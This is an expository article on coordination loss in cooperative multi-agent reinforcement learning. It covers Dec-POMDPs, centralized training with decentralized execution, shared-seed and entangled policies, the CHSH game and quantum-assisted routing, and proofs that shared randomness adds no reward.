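# Coordination lost when jointly trained agents must act from local observations

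## Joint training, separate action: the setting and its terms

A multi-agent system is a set of decision-makers, or agents, that act in the same environment. In the cooperative case the agents share one goal, as when radio transmitters divide up a channel, robots clear a warehouse, or language models each write part of a program. Engineers often train such a team together, in a simulator that exposes every agent's observations, and then deploy it so that each agent acts only on its own. The team then cannot produce some joint behaviours that a single controller with a full view could produce easily. The amount of reward lost and the reasons for the loss vary from case to case, and the reasons are easy to confuse without a precise model of the situation.

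### The decentralized POMDP

The usual model is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues introduced it in 2002 for planning problems, and most research on cooperative learning has since adopted it. A small example illustrates all of its parts. Two transmitters share a radio channel. Each has a packet waiting with probability one half, independently of the other, and each sees only its own queue. The team scores 1 if exactly one of them transmits a packet. It scores 0 if neither transmits or if both do, since simultaneous packets collide.

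Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, defines a Dec-POMDP by the following parts:

- Agents, numbered 1 to *n*. The example has two.
- States, which are complete descriptions of the situation, with a probability for each possible starting state. Here a state is a pair $(q_1, q_2)$, where $q_i$ is 1 if transmitter *i* has a packet and 0 if its queue is empty. The four states each have probability one quarter.
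- Actions, a set for each agent. All agents choose at the same moment, and the combination of their choices is the joint action. A transmitter can send or wait. If it chooses to send with an empty queue, nothing goes out.
- Transitions, which give the probability of each next state, given the current state and the joint action. The example ends after one step and so has no use for them. In a longer version they would describe how sent packets leave the queues and new ones arrive.
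- Observations, one for each agent at each step, with probabilities that depend on the state and on the actions just taken. Transmitter *i* observes $q_i$, without error.
- A common reward, one number for the whole team, which depends on the state and the joint action. Write $x_i = 1$ if transmitter *i* has a packet and sends it, and $x_i = 0$ otherwise. The reward is then $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$.
- A horizon, the number of steps. Here it is 1. Where a problem has no fixed end, a discount factor below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

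The team aims to maximize expected total reward. Every agent receives the same reward, so a bad result in a Dec-POMDP never comes from a conflict of interest. The agents do not need to see the reward to act, but it matters in choosing their policies. Amato distinguishes the agents from the training algorithm because the two may have very different information.

The example is a simplified member of an old family of test problems. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) traces the family to a 1996 problem by Ooi and Wornell, in which any number of agents share a channel that carries one packet per step, and to a partially observable two-agent version that Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein published in 2004. Later versions differ mostly in what the agents see. In *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014), an agent learns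 only whether a collision has occurred. In *A Novel Point-based Algorithm for Multi-agent Control Using the Common Information Approach* (2023), each agent knows its own packet arrivals but not the other's, as in the example.

The even odds in the example also matter, because they leave neither transmitter as the obvious one to favour. *Optimizing Memory-Bounded Controllers for Decentralized POMDPs* (2012) uses a version in which the first agent has a message on each step with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. Only the first has one at the start, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the first agent always sends and the second never does, the expected total is 1 for the opening step plus 0.9 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 8.1 for the later steps, or 9.1. The paper's optimization methods reached the same value, so always giving one agent the channel works well at these uneven odds.

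### Histories and policies

An agent's history is the record of what it has observed and done so far, $h_i = (o_{i,0}, a_{i,0}, o_{i,1}, \dots, o_{i,t})$. Amato starts the record with the first action and mentions in a footnote that others start with an observation. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) and *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) both start with an observation. The transmitter example requires this version because each transmitter observes its queue before its only choice, so its history is that single observation. The record matters a good deal in longer problems. For example, a node that receives only collision signals has to remember them to form any idea of the other node's queue. Some well-known methods nevertheless let an agent react to its latest observation alone,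 and Amato warns that such policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history.

An agent's local policy gives the probability $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ of each action, given that agent's own history. For a transmitter, the policy is a single number $p_i$, the probability of sending when it has a packet, because its choice has no effect when its queue is empty.

A joint policy gives the probability $\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h})$ of each combination of actions, given the histories of all the agents. Amato, like most authors in the field, reserves the term for a set of local policies, one per agent. In a wider sense, which any comparison with a central controller requires, it also covers rules that the agents could never carry out separately. The rule "If both have packets, only transmitter 1 sends; otherwise whoever has a packet sends" is one example. Rules that draw both actions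 together also count. For instance, one formulation of the two-agent channel problem in *Action Recommendations for Sequentially Rational Strategic Agents* (2026) lets a designer pick the two agents' transmissions as a pair, from one probability distribution over pairs.

A product policy is a joint policy made of local policies that randomize independently, so that the probabilities multiply:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$$

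When both transmitters have packets, they both send with probability $p_1p_2$, only the first sends with probability $p_1(1-p_2)$, and so on. If $p_1 = p_2 = 1/2$, each of the four combinations has probability $1/4$.

The formula imposes two restrictions, and either can be dropped without the other. The product makes the agents' choices independent once the histories are fixed, and the subscript on $h_i$ confines each agent to its own history. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) describes a method whose policy keeps the product but gives every factor the joint history, $\prod_i \pi(a_i \mid \mathbf{h})$. Under such a policy, transmitter 2 can hold back exactly when transmitter 1 has a packet. A coin that both transmitters can see removes only the independence restriction, because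 it ties their choices together without telling either one about the other's queue.

The same definitions apply to language models. In *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat a model's prompt as its observation and its whole response as its action, with one reward for the team. Chen and colleagues write the deployed team's behaviour as the product above, with each model's context window holding its history. If a system allows messages, they are part of the actions and later appear in the other agents' observations.

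### What training may see and deployment removes

Centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE) means training agents with information they will not have when they act. Amato notes that nobody seems to have defined CTDE formally, and takes it to include any information or coordination that is available during learning but not at execution. The underlying idea goes back at least to the 1950s, when economists who studied teams thought of working out a solution for the whole team and then giving each member a part.

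In the most common form, training produces two kinds of component. Each agent has an actor, which is its local policy. The team has a critic, a learned estimate of how much reward the current policies will go on to collect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists what the training side may observe: the global state, the joint actions, even the other agents' hidden states. A basic version runs as follows. The agents act in a simulator, each by its own local policy. The critic, which sees all the histories, compares what happened with what it expected:

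$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\mathbf{h}') - V(\mathbf{h})$$

Here *r* is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor, and *V* is the critic's estimate before and after the step. Each agent makes the action it has just taken somewhat more likely, given its history at that step, if δ is positive, and less likely if δ is negative. The critic then corrects its estimate, and the loop repeats.

When $p_1 = p_2 = 1/2$, a well-trained critic predicts a reward of 1/2 whether both transmitters have packets or only transmitter 1 does. If both have packets and send, the reward is 0, so δ is −1/2 and both lower their probability of sending. If only transmitter 1 has a packet and sends it, the reward is 1, so transmitter 1 raises its probability. The critic receives information about which situation has arisen, but transmitter 1 does not, so it must use the same $p_1$ in both. The critic is not used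 at deployment, so only $p_1$ and $p_2$ remain.

The extra information has uses beyond training a critic. Chen and colleagues also give each agent a module that learns to predict hidden facts about the task and its partner's next action. During training, a labelling rule derives the correct answers from the finished episode and the environment's internal state. At deployment, the labels and prediction outputs are gone, but the agent still has the module's internal summary, which it computes from its own information. Other methods use a teacher, a joint policy that acts with full information during training. *ACPO* (2026), a paper on policy optimization for such teams, describes how these methods then distil the teacher by training a local policy for each agent to imitate it. The paper classes them separately and reserves the term CTDE for methods whose policies are local throughout, whereas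 Amato counts both as CTDE. The distinction matters because the teacher can do things that the local policies imitating it cannot.

In many teams, the agents also share one policy network. *Merging model-based control with multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-agent cooperative teaming strategies* (2026) does this for agents of the same type, and each agent runs its own copy on its own observation. Bhustali and colleagues add the agent's number to the input so copies of one network can learn different behaviour.

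Centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE) has two main alternatives. Under centralized execution, one controller receives every observation and issues every action, even after deployment. Under separate training, each agent learns from its own history and the team reward, treating the other agents as part of the environment. That environment keeps changing as the others learn, but the method needs no simulator or central training phase.

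| Arrangement | What training may use | What an agent's action may depend on after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Centralized execution | All agents' information | All agents' histories |
| CTDE | All agents' information | Its own history |
| Separate training | Its own history and the team reward | Its own history |

CTDE and separate training both produce a product policy unless the designers add a shared signal. They differ in how they search for that policy, and the central information used in CTDE does not always help. Amato reports that methods with a centralized critic often perform about as well as separately trained ones and sometimes worse.

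A central controller can imitate any set of local policies, so the best centralized policy is never worse than the best decentralized one. In practice, though, a trained decentralized system can outperform a trained centralized one. Chen and colleagues trained a single model with both reading and writing tools on a file-management task, and it succeeded in 66.9% of cases. Two models that split the tools and exchanged messages succeeded in 58.9% of cases when trained with an ordinary centralized critic, and in 73.0% with the added prediction module.

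### Why designers accept the restriction

A central controller has to collect every observation and send back every action before the team can move. Amato describes this as assuming fast, free and perfect communication. Real links add delay, cost money and sometimes fail. The transmitters would have to ask about each other's queues over the same channel they are trying to share.

The other obstacle is the number of joint actions and observations. Four agents with four actions each have 256 joint actions, and ten such agents have more than a million. Joint observations multiply in the same way. Bhustali and colleagues give this growth as the main reason to decentralize the maintenance of large infrastructure. For language models, *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists parallel inference and flexible deployment as reasons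 to decentralize. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025) adds shorter prompts, respect for access controls and less leakage of information between roles.

The loss from acting on local observations can be small. Bhustali and colleagues measured it on simulated systems of four deteriorating components, each with an agent that decides when to inspect and repair it. The systems were small enough to compute a near-optimal centralized plan for comparison. When a system needed all four components to work, the trained decentralized policies fell short of that plan by 0.3% on average. When it needed only one, the average shortfall was 10.3%, and the best method's was 6.3%. Redundancy probably hurts because one repair may be enough, and each agent can either duplicate another's work or wrongly leave it to the others. These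 percentages include both the loss that no set of local policies could have avoided and the loss from imperfect training, and they don't show how much each contributes.

A team that coordinates well under a central controller may stop doing so after deployment for any of four reasons, and more than one can apply at once:

- No shared randomness: the transmitters have no common coin, so they cannot randomize over who sends without sometimes both sending or both waiting.
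- Private information: transmitter 1 does not know whether transmitter 2 has a packet, so it cannot make its choice depend on that.
- Identical copies: two transmitters that run the same policy and see the same thing send with the same probability, and nothing marks out one of them to go first.
- Training that aims at something the agents cannot execute: a teacher that sees both queues can demonstrate a division of the channel that no pair of local policies reproduces.

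## Which joint behaviours agents can produce without communicating

Some joint policies require a central controller, while others require only equipment that the agents can carry with them. *Learning to Coordinate via Quantum Entanglement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gardiner, Romero and colleagues, 2026) sorts joint policies into five nested classes according to what a team needs to execute them.

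### Five nested classes

From narrowest to widest, the classes are:

- Product policies, $\prod_{i} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, as defined above. Each agent may toss a private coin, but the agents have nothing in common except a plan made beforehand.

- Shared-seed policies. Every agent also holds a copy of the same random value *x*, which has probability *q(x)*. A list of random numbers copied to all the agents before deployment is enough:

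$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \sum_{x} q(x) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_i \mid x, h_i)$$

- Entangled policies. Each agent holds one part of a quantum system that someone prepared in advance, and its own history determines which measurement it makes on that part. The matrix ρ describes the prepared system, and $M_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ is the matrix for outcome $a_i$ of agent *i*'s measurement. The symbol ⊗ combines the agents' matrices into one for the whole system, and "tr" adds up the diagonal entries, which gives a probability:

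$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \mathrm{tr}\Big(\rho \bigotimes_{i=1}^{n} M_i(a_i \mid h_i)\Big)$$

- Non-signalling policies. The definition names no equipment. It requires that, however one divides the team into groups *I* and *J*, the actions of *J* reveal nothing about the histories of *I*:

$$\sum_{\mathbf{a}_I} \pi(\mathbf{a}_I, \mathbf{a}_J \mid \mathbf{h}_I, \mathbf{h}_J) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}_I} \pi(\mathbf{a}_I, \mathbf{a}_J \mid \mathbf{h}'_I, \mathbf{h}_J)$$

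- Unrestricted policies. Any $\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h})$ counts. In general, a team needs messages or a central controller to carry one out.

These formulas describe the agents' choices at a single step. In a longer task, the agents use a fresh seed value or quantum system at each step. They could also use parts of one quantum system at different steps, but Gardiner and colleagues leave this to future work.

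### What a shared seed adds

Suppose two agents observe nothing, each outputs one bit, and the aim is to produce (0,1) half the time and (1,0) the other half. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the agents' probabilities of outputting 1. Under a product policy, (1,1) has probability $p_1p_2$ and (0,0) has probability $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. Both are zero only when one agent always outputs 1 and the other always outputs 0. The team can therefore produce (0,1) every time or (1,0) every time, but not a mixture of the two. If the agents toss independent fair coins, each of the four pairs has probability 1/4, so they produce a wrong pair half the time.

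With one fair coin that both can see, the problem disappears. Agent 1 outputs what the coin shows, and agent 2 outputs the opposite.

Gardiner and colleagues state that the shared-seed class is the convex hull of the product class, meaning the set of all weighted averages of product policies. Once the agents have read a particular value of *x*, they follow a product policy, so their overall behaviour is an average of product policies with weights *q(x)*. Conversely, agents can produce any weighted average of product policies by numbering those policies and using the seed to select one. The product class is not itself convex. In the example, it contains "always (0,1)" and "always (1,0)" but not their equal-weight average.

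Agents that share a random seed also don't need private randomness. *Bell nonlocality* (Brunner, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2013), a review of the physics, shows how to move each agent's private randomness into the seed, where the other agents ignore it. Each seed value then fixes each agent's action for every history, so every shared-seed policy is an average of deterministic ones. For example, if two agents each receive one bit and output one bit, each has four deterministic rules, and every shared-seed policy is a mixture of the 16 possible pairs. This does not establish whether the extra behaviours a seed allows ever earn a team more reward.

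### The CHSH game

The standard example of a task where a seed is not enough comes from physics. Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt published the underlying inequality in 1969, and Cleve, Høyer and colleagues (2010), in *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies*, present it as a cooperative game. A referee draws two random bits, *x* and *y*, and gives *x* to agent 1 and *y* to agent 2. All four combinations are equally likely. Agent 1 outputs a bit *a* and agent 2 a bit *b*, without communicating. The team wins if

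$$a \oplus b = x \wedge y$$

The left side, the XOR of the outputs, is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. The right side is 1 only if both inputs are 1. So the agents must give different outputs when *x* = *y* = 1 and equal outputs in the other three cases.

A deterministic pair of rules amounts to four bits: $a_0$ and $a_1$, agent 1's outputs for inputs 0 and 1, and $b_0$ and $b_1$, the same for agent 2. To win every case, these bits must satisfy

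$$a_0 \oplus b_0 = 0, \qquad a_0 \oplus b_1 = 0, \qquad a_1 \oplus b_0 = 0, \qquad a_1 \oplus b_1 = 1$$

XOR is addition with 1 + 1 = 0. If we add the four equations, each of the four bits appears twice on the left, so the left sides sum to 0. The right sides sum to 1, so no choice of bits can satisfy all four equations. For the same reason, the number of failed equations is always odd, so every pair of rules wins either three cases or one. The agents win three if both always output 0, so the best deterministic score is 3/4. Private coins and seeds only average over deterministic pairs, so they cannot raise the score above 3/4.

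Entanglement raises the limit. Suppose the two agents hold one photon each from a pair prepared in a Bell state, a standard form of two-particle entanglement. Each agent sends its photon through a polarizing beam splitter turned to an angle of its choice, and outputs 0 or 1 depending on which exit the photon takes. For the state that Cleve and colleagues use, quantum theory gives equal outputs with probability $\cos^2$ of the difference between the two angles. Their strategy uses these angles:

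| *x*, *y* | Agent 1's angle | Agent 2's angle | Difference | Outputs must be | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0° | 22.5° | 22.5° | equal | 0.854 |
| 0, 1 | 0° | −22.5° | 22.5° | equal | 0.854 |
| 1, 0 | 45° | 22.5° | 22.5° | equal | 0.854 |
| 1, 1 | 45° | −22.5° | 67.5° | different | 0.854 |

The four angles are −22.5°, 0°, 22.5° and 45°. The outputs usually agree when the agents use neighbouring angles, which are 22.5° apart, and usually differ when they use the first and last, which are 67.5° apart. The team wins with probability $\cos^2(22.5°) \approx 0.854$ in every case.

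The agents exchange no messages. Each photon takes either exit with probability one half, whatever angle the other agent has chosen, so neither agent can learn the other's input from its own result. A seed cannot reproduce the photons' results because each seed value fixes all four bits in advance, and the equations above rule out a perfect set. The photons have no predetermined results for measurements that nobody made. Experiments have confirmed the quantum predictions since 1972, and work on these experiments earned Alain Aspect, John Clauser and Anton Zeilinger the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics.

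Entanglement has a limit too. Write each output as +1 or −1, let $A_x$ and $B_y$ stand for the two agents' measurements, and define

$$S = A_0B_0 + A_0B_1 + A_1B_0 - A_1B_1$$

If $\langle S \rangle$ is the average value of $S$, the probability of winning is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \langle S \rangle/4)$. In quantum theory the measurements are matrices, and the order of multiplication can matter. Since each measurement squared is the identity, $S^2$ equals 4 plus or minus the product of $A_0A_1 - A_1A_0$ and $B_0B_1 - B_1B_0$. Neither difference can exceed 2 in size, so $S^2$ is at most 8, $S$ is at most $2\sqrt{2}$, and the probability of winning is at most about 0.854. If the order does not matter for one agent's measurements, the extra term vanishes, $S$ is at most 2, and the limit is again 3/4, so exceeding 3/4 requires both agents to have measurements whose order matters.

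The non-signalling condition alone would allow a perfect score. A hypothetical device with one terminal for each agent could take *x* and *y* and return one of the two winning pairs of outputs, each with probability one half. Physicists call this device a PR box, after Popescu and Rohrlich. Each agent's output is a fair coin toss whatever the other's input, so the device transmits nothing between them. The quantum limit means that no entangled system can act as a PR box. For agents with one input bit and one output bit, *Measuring Bell non-locality in the presence of signaling* (2026) describes every non-signalling policy as a mixture of the 16 deterministic pairs and eight versions of the PR box.

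The class of non-signalling behaviours is useful, even though nobody can build its extreme members, because the best score within it is an upper limit for any team that does not communicate, whatever equipment the team has. Brunner and colleagues point out that linear programming finds this score efficiently.

### Naming another agent's bit

Some tasks are out of reach even for a PR box. Let a referee give agent 1 a random bit *x*, and let the team win if agent 2 outputs *x*. Under a non-signalling policy, agent 2's probability of outputting 1 is some number *r* that does not depend on *x*. The team then wins with probability

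$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - r) + \tfrac{1}{2}r = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The answer is the same for every *r*, so neither a shared random seed nor entanglement helps the team do better than guessing. If agent 1 may send one bit, it can send *x*, and the team always wins.

The transmitters in the channel example cannot follow the rule that transmitter 2 holds back exactly when transmitter 1 has a packet, for the same reason. Transmitter 2's action would reveal whether transmitter 1 has a packet.

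One bit of communication is also enough for a perfect score in the CHSH game. Agent 1 sends *x* and outputs 0, and agent 2 outputs $x \wedge y$. This policy and the PR box both win every time, but only the message-based policy makes agent 2's output depend on agent 1's input. The three tasks together separate all five classes:

| Class | Even mix of (0,1) and (1,0) | Best score in the CHSH game | Best score at naming the other's bit |
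|---|---|---|---|
| Product | No | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Shared seed | Yes | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Entangled | Yes | 0.854 | 1/2 |
| Non-signalling | Yes | 1 | 1/2 |
| Unrestricted | Yes | 1 | 1 |

Entanglement helps more in some games than in others. Cleve and colleagues analyse a game in which the agents try to convince a referee that they can colour a ring of *n* points with two colours so that neighbours differ, which is impossible when *n* is odd. The referee asks each agent for the colour of one point, and the two points are either the same or adjacent. For a ring of three, the best score is 5/6 without entanglement and about 0.933 with it. In their "magic square" game, entanglement raises the best score from 17/18 to exactly 1.

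### Training agents to use entanglement

The strategies above came from mathematical analysis. Gardiner and colleagues asked whether agents could find such strategies by trial and error. Their method divides the policy into a coordinator, which simulates the quantum measurements and gives each agent a piece of advice $x_i$, and individual policies, with which each agent acts on its advice and its own history $h_i$. The advice has the distribution $\mathrm{tr}(\rho \bigotimes_i M_i(x_i \mid h_i))$, so in deployment each agent could obtain its advice by measuring its own part of the quantum system.

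Training adjusts the measurements by gradient ascent, and the difficulty is keeping them physically valid. The matrices for a measurement's possible outcomes must have no negative eigenvalues and sum to the identity matrix. The paper's *QuantumSoftmax* function takes any square matrices, averages each with its conjugate transpose, and applies the matrix exponential to get positive matrices $R_j$. It then sums these to get a matrix *S* (unrelated to the *S* above) and returns $S^{-1/2} R_j S^{-1/2}$ for each outcome. An ordinary softmax turns arbitrary numbers into probabilities in much the same way.

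The team tested the method on four single-round games in which the agents learned only whether they had won. In the GHZ game, three agents receive one of the bit strings 000, 110, 101 and 011, one bit each. The sum of their outputs must be even for 000 and odd otherwise. In the rendezvous games, two agents start at random points on a graph and win if a single move each brings them to the same point. Each game had 30 training runs of 5,000 steps, and the researchers kept the best strategy from each run. They report the worst run as a share of the largest possible gain over agents without entanglement:

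| Game | Best score without entanglement | Upper limit with entanglement | Gain achieved by the worst of 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHSH | 0.750 | 0.854 | 99.9% |
| GHZ | 0.750 | 1 | 98.6% |
| Rendezvous, "Tetra" graph | 0.625 | 0.645 | 84.3% |
| Rendezvous, "Cube" graph | 0.3125 | 0.3225 | 40.9% |

The results depended on a training bonus for random behaviour. When it was removed, at least one run in every game failed to beat the best strategy available without entanglement. The researchers suspect that training gets stuck because that strategy can be fully deterministic. A provable gain can also be tiny. In the rendezvous results for the "Cube" graph, the worst run won about 0.4 percentage points more often than is possible without entanglement.

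In *Quantum Advantage in Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Dahia and Szabo (2026) compared CHSH agents of different types, including ordinary agents, agents that used quantum circuits without entanglement, and agents that shared one of four Bell states. Each pair had four trainable parameters, and each type had 10 runs of 20,000 steps. The ordinary agents and the unentangled circuits levelled off at or below 0.75, so the quantum circuit alone gave no advantage. All four entangled versions passed 0.75 and approached 0.854, although two of them learned more slowly and less steadily.

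The clearest gap appeared when both inputs were 1, where the unentangled circuits won about 65% of the time and the entangled ones 75% to 85%. An ordinary strategy can win this case every time if agent 1 copies its input and agent 2 always outputs 0; they then lose only when *x* = 1 and *y* = 0. This contradicts Dahia and Szabo's conclusion that no ordinary strategy can resolve the case. The limit of 3/4 applies to the average win rate over all four cases.

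They also object that the coordinator of Gardiner and colleagues is a shared model at run time, which makes the system partly centralized. This is true of the simulation, but in the formula for the advice, each agent's measurement depends only on its own history. Gardiner and colleagues also prove that separate agents with the same quantum system could do just as much without the coordinator.

Dahia and Szabo found that entanglement did not help two to four agents move across a grid towards a common goal without colliding. Quantum circuits without entanglement succeeded in about 85% of episodes and ordinary agents in about 40%, while the entangled versions mostly failed. The failure is less surprising given that every agent could see the positions of all the agents and the goal. Agents with the same information can produce any joint policy by using only a shared seed to draw the joint action.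 Entanglement can make more joint policies possible only when agents have private information.

Bugu (2026), in *Payoff-Free Coordination Reveals Hidden Quantum Correlation Structure*, studies entanglement among identical agents. Suppose *N* agents apply the same rule to the same seed and each chooses one of *M* actions. Once they have read the seed, they choose independently with the same probabilities, so any two of them pick the same action at least 1/*M* of the time. Now give each agent one particle of a W state, a quantum state in which exactly one agent's measurement yields 1. That agent takes action 1, and the others choose evenly among the remaining actions. Two agents now coincide with probability

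$$\frac{1 - 2/N}{M - 1}$$

This is below 1/*M* whenever *N* is less than 2*M*. In noisy simulations with four actions, the rate was 0.122 for three agents and 0.205 for five, compared with a minimum of 0.25 for identical agents with a seed.

The comparison depends on every agent receiving the same seed value. Shuffling *N* cards, one of them marked, and dealing one to each agent would produce exactly the same behaviour as the W state. The quantum state acts as a correlation device that sends the agents different private signals, and they need it only because nothing else distinguishes them.

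### A routing task with many steps

In *Entanglement improves coordination in distributed systems*, Ferreira da Silva and Wehner (2026) designed a more practical task. Customers arrive in pairs, one at each of two routers, and each router sends its customer to one of two servers. A router sees only how long its own customer's job will take. A server without customers works on a background task and gets disproportionately more done in long uninterrupted stretches. Sending the customers to different servers shortens their wait but interrupts more background work.

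The team therefore wants to split only the pairs that benefit most. For jobs of length $x_1$ and $x_2$, the reduction in waiting from a split is

$$w(x_1, x_2) = c_1x_1x_2 + c_2(x_1 + x_2)$$

where the constants depend on how busy the system is. The best rule splits a pair when *w* exceeds a threshold, but neither router can compute *w*, because each knows only one of the two lengths. As in the CHSH game, the routers can prepare for this with a seed or do somewhat better with entangled particles, each measuring its own at an angle that depends on its customer's job.

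Ferreira da Silva and Wehner proved that entangled routers beat any routers with a seed when the servers are busy 80% of the time and the team splits between 7.5% and 32.5% of pairs. They measured how much longer customers wait than they would with fully informed routers. Entanglement cut this excess by up to 21%, or 0.073 times the average job length, with no loss of background work. The total wait at these settings ranges from 4 average job lengths, if the routers split every pair, to 6.5, if they split none, so entanglement shortens it by less than 2%.

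They then simulated customers who arrive independently. The routers had to hold customers until the next tick of a common clock, so that both would measure matching particles. Waiting times fell by at most 5% to 14%, depending on the load, and by up to 18% when arrivals came in bursts. For a fair comparison, the routers without entanglement also used a clock, although they could have sent customers on at once. The simulated savings may therefore overstate the advantage over the best ordinary system.

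Gardiner and colleagues trained agents on the paired version. The reward for each uninterrupted stretch of background work was the square of its length, and a penalty kept the average wait under a limit. For most levels of background work, the learned policies had shorter waits than the best possible policy with a seed. Both papers consider only policies that treat the two servers alike. Ferreira da Silva and Wehner argue that this restriction does not worsen performance, but Gardiner and colleagues note that in some settings it may exclude the best policy, such as one that favours one server. The advantage has therefore been shown only among policies that treat the servers alike.

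### What the hardware would have to do

All of these training runs and routing tests used ordinary computers to simulate the quantum measurements. Simulation works for training, where all the observations are in one place, but not for deployment, because calculating the joint outcome requires every agent's history. In deployment, each agent would need its own part of a real entangled system and equipment to make the measurements it has learned. Each decision uses up one shared system, so the agents would have to store a supply in quantum memories or receive new ones continuously, for instance as photons sent through optical fibre.

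Researchers disagree about how close this is. Gardiner and colleagues call it a nontrivial feat even in simple cases. Arun, Chidambaram and Aaronson (2025), in *Faster-than-light coordination for networked systems with quantum non-local games*, report both positive and negative results for computer networks, and write that existing small devices could deliver many of the advantages, often at room temperature. Entangled photons can be distributed over ordinary cables. *Quantum entanglement distribution coexisting with high-rate, broadband classical optical communications* (2026) reports sending one photon of each entangled pair through 24.4 km of installed fibre between Evanston and Chicago, alongside 1.6 terabits per second of normal traffic.

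Imperfect equipment would reduce the gain. In the CHSH game, suppose a fraction *v* of the entangled pairs arrive intact and the rest give random outputs. The team wins with probability 0.5 + 0.354*v*, so it does better than agents without entanglement only if more than about 71% of the pairs are intact. Ferreira da Silva and Wehner assumed perfect pairs that are always available, and left the corresponding threshold for their routers to later work.

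Entanglement is worth this trouble only where messages are impossible or too slow. A message and its reply take up to about a millisecond between sites 100 km apart, while a router may have to decide within tens of microseconds. Gardiner and colleagues, most of whom work at the stock exchange operator Nasdaq, cite high-frequency trading as another case. Even in these cases, agents could often use slightly outdated messages, and Ferreira da Silva and Wehner did not compare entangled routers with ordinary routers that use such messages.

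## When acting independently costs a team nothing, and when it does

Two agents with private coins cannot produce an even mix of (0,1) and (1,0), but they don't need to if they score 1 whenever their outputs differ. Agent 1 can always output 0 and agent 2 can always output 1. More generally, a team with one known common reward, full memory and a fixed number of steps gets as much reward from its best product policy as from its best shared-seed policy. A shared seed can raise the reward when agents forget, or when the team must also keep the average of some other quantity within a limit.

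### Why a shared seed adds no reward

Let $V(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of joint policy $\pi$ in a task with finitely many actions, observations and steps. If the agents read a new seed value at each step, let $x$ be the whole list of values.

1. For any particular *x*, each agent acts on its own history alone, so the team follows a product policy, $\pi^x$. The seed carries no information about the task, so the states and observations have the same probabilities whatever *x* is. The value of the seeded policy is therefore a plain average:

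$$V(\pi) = \sum_x q(x)\, V(\pi^x)$$

2. At least one member of an average is as large as the average. Some value $x^*$ therefore has $V(\pi^{x^*}) \ge V(\pi)$. The designers can find $x^*$ before deployment, give each agent its part of $\pi^{x^*}$, and discard the seed.

3. Private coins are unnecessary too. The value of a product policy is a sum over all the ways a run can go, each weighted by its probability. That probability contains one factor $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ for each choice an agent makes. Histories grow at every step, so an agent never meets the same history twice in a run, and no factor appears twice. With everything else held fixed, the value is then linear in the probabilities that agent *i* uses at $h_i$, and moving all the probability to the best action cannot lower it. Repeating this for every history of every agent gives a deterministic policy that is at least as good.

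In the channel example, a transmitter with a packet sends with probability $p_1$ or $p_2$. Averaging the reward over the four queue states gives

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_1 + p_2 - p_1p_2)$$

If both probabilities are 1/2, the team earns 3/8. If the transmitters can also see a common coin that decides which of them may send, they earn 1/2. They could earn the same 1/2 without the coin by always using either of the two rules it picks between, "transmitter 1 may send" or "transmitter 2 may send". The formula also illustrates step 3. Its slope in $p_1$ is $(1-p_2)/2$, which is never negative, so raising $p_1$ to 1 cannot lower the team's earnings, and it brings them to 1/2 whatever $p_2$ is.

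In *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions*, Yüksel and Saldi (2016) prove the result for shared randomness in static teams, where no agent's action affects what another agent observes. They prove separately that private randomness does not help teams whose members act in sequence. Their argument is that the expected cost is linear on a convex set whose extreme points are the deterministic policies. A construction by the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen connects the two settings by turning any task with countably many possible observations into a static one. It draws the observations from a fixed reference distribution and multiplies the cost by the ratio of the true probability to the reference probability.

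*Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) proves that every Dec-POMDP has at least one optimal deterministic joint policy. An agent with a deterministic policy can work out its past actions from its observations, so it only has to store the observations.

The argument does not extend to entangled agents. *The Quantum Advantage in Decentralized Control* (2022) gives the same proof for seeds and notes that non-signalling policies can beat every deterministic one, as the CHSH game shows. Step 1 fails for non-signalling policies because they need not be averages of product policies. Yüksel and Saldi warn against assuming that a joint policy must be such an average if each agent's own action depends only on its own observation; the PR box is a counterexample.

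### What the argument assumes

Each assumption rules out a different way for randomness to become useful:

- The agents share one reward. If their interests differ, the seed value that is best for one agent may be bad for another. An opponent could also learn a fixed choice and exploit it.

- The team knows the reward, or at least has probabilities for the possible rewards. Suppose a prize is in one of two boxes, the agents get it only if both open the right one, and they want the best guaranteed chance of success. Any deterministic plan guarantees 0, independent fair coins guarantee 1/4, and a shared coin guarantees 1/2. The worst case of an average can be better than the worst case of every member. If the team instead believes that each box is equally likely, it can always open the first and succeed half the time.

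- Expected reward is all that matters. A limit on some other quantity can exclude the best member of the average even if the average itself is allowed.

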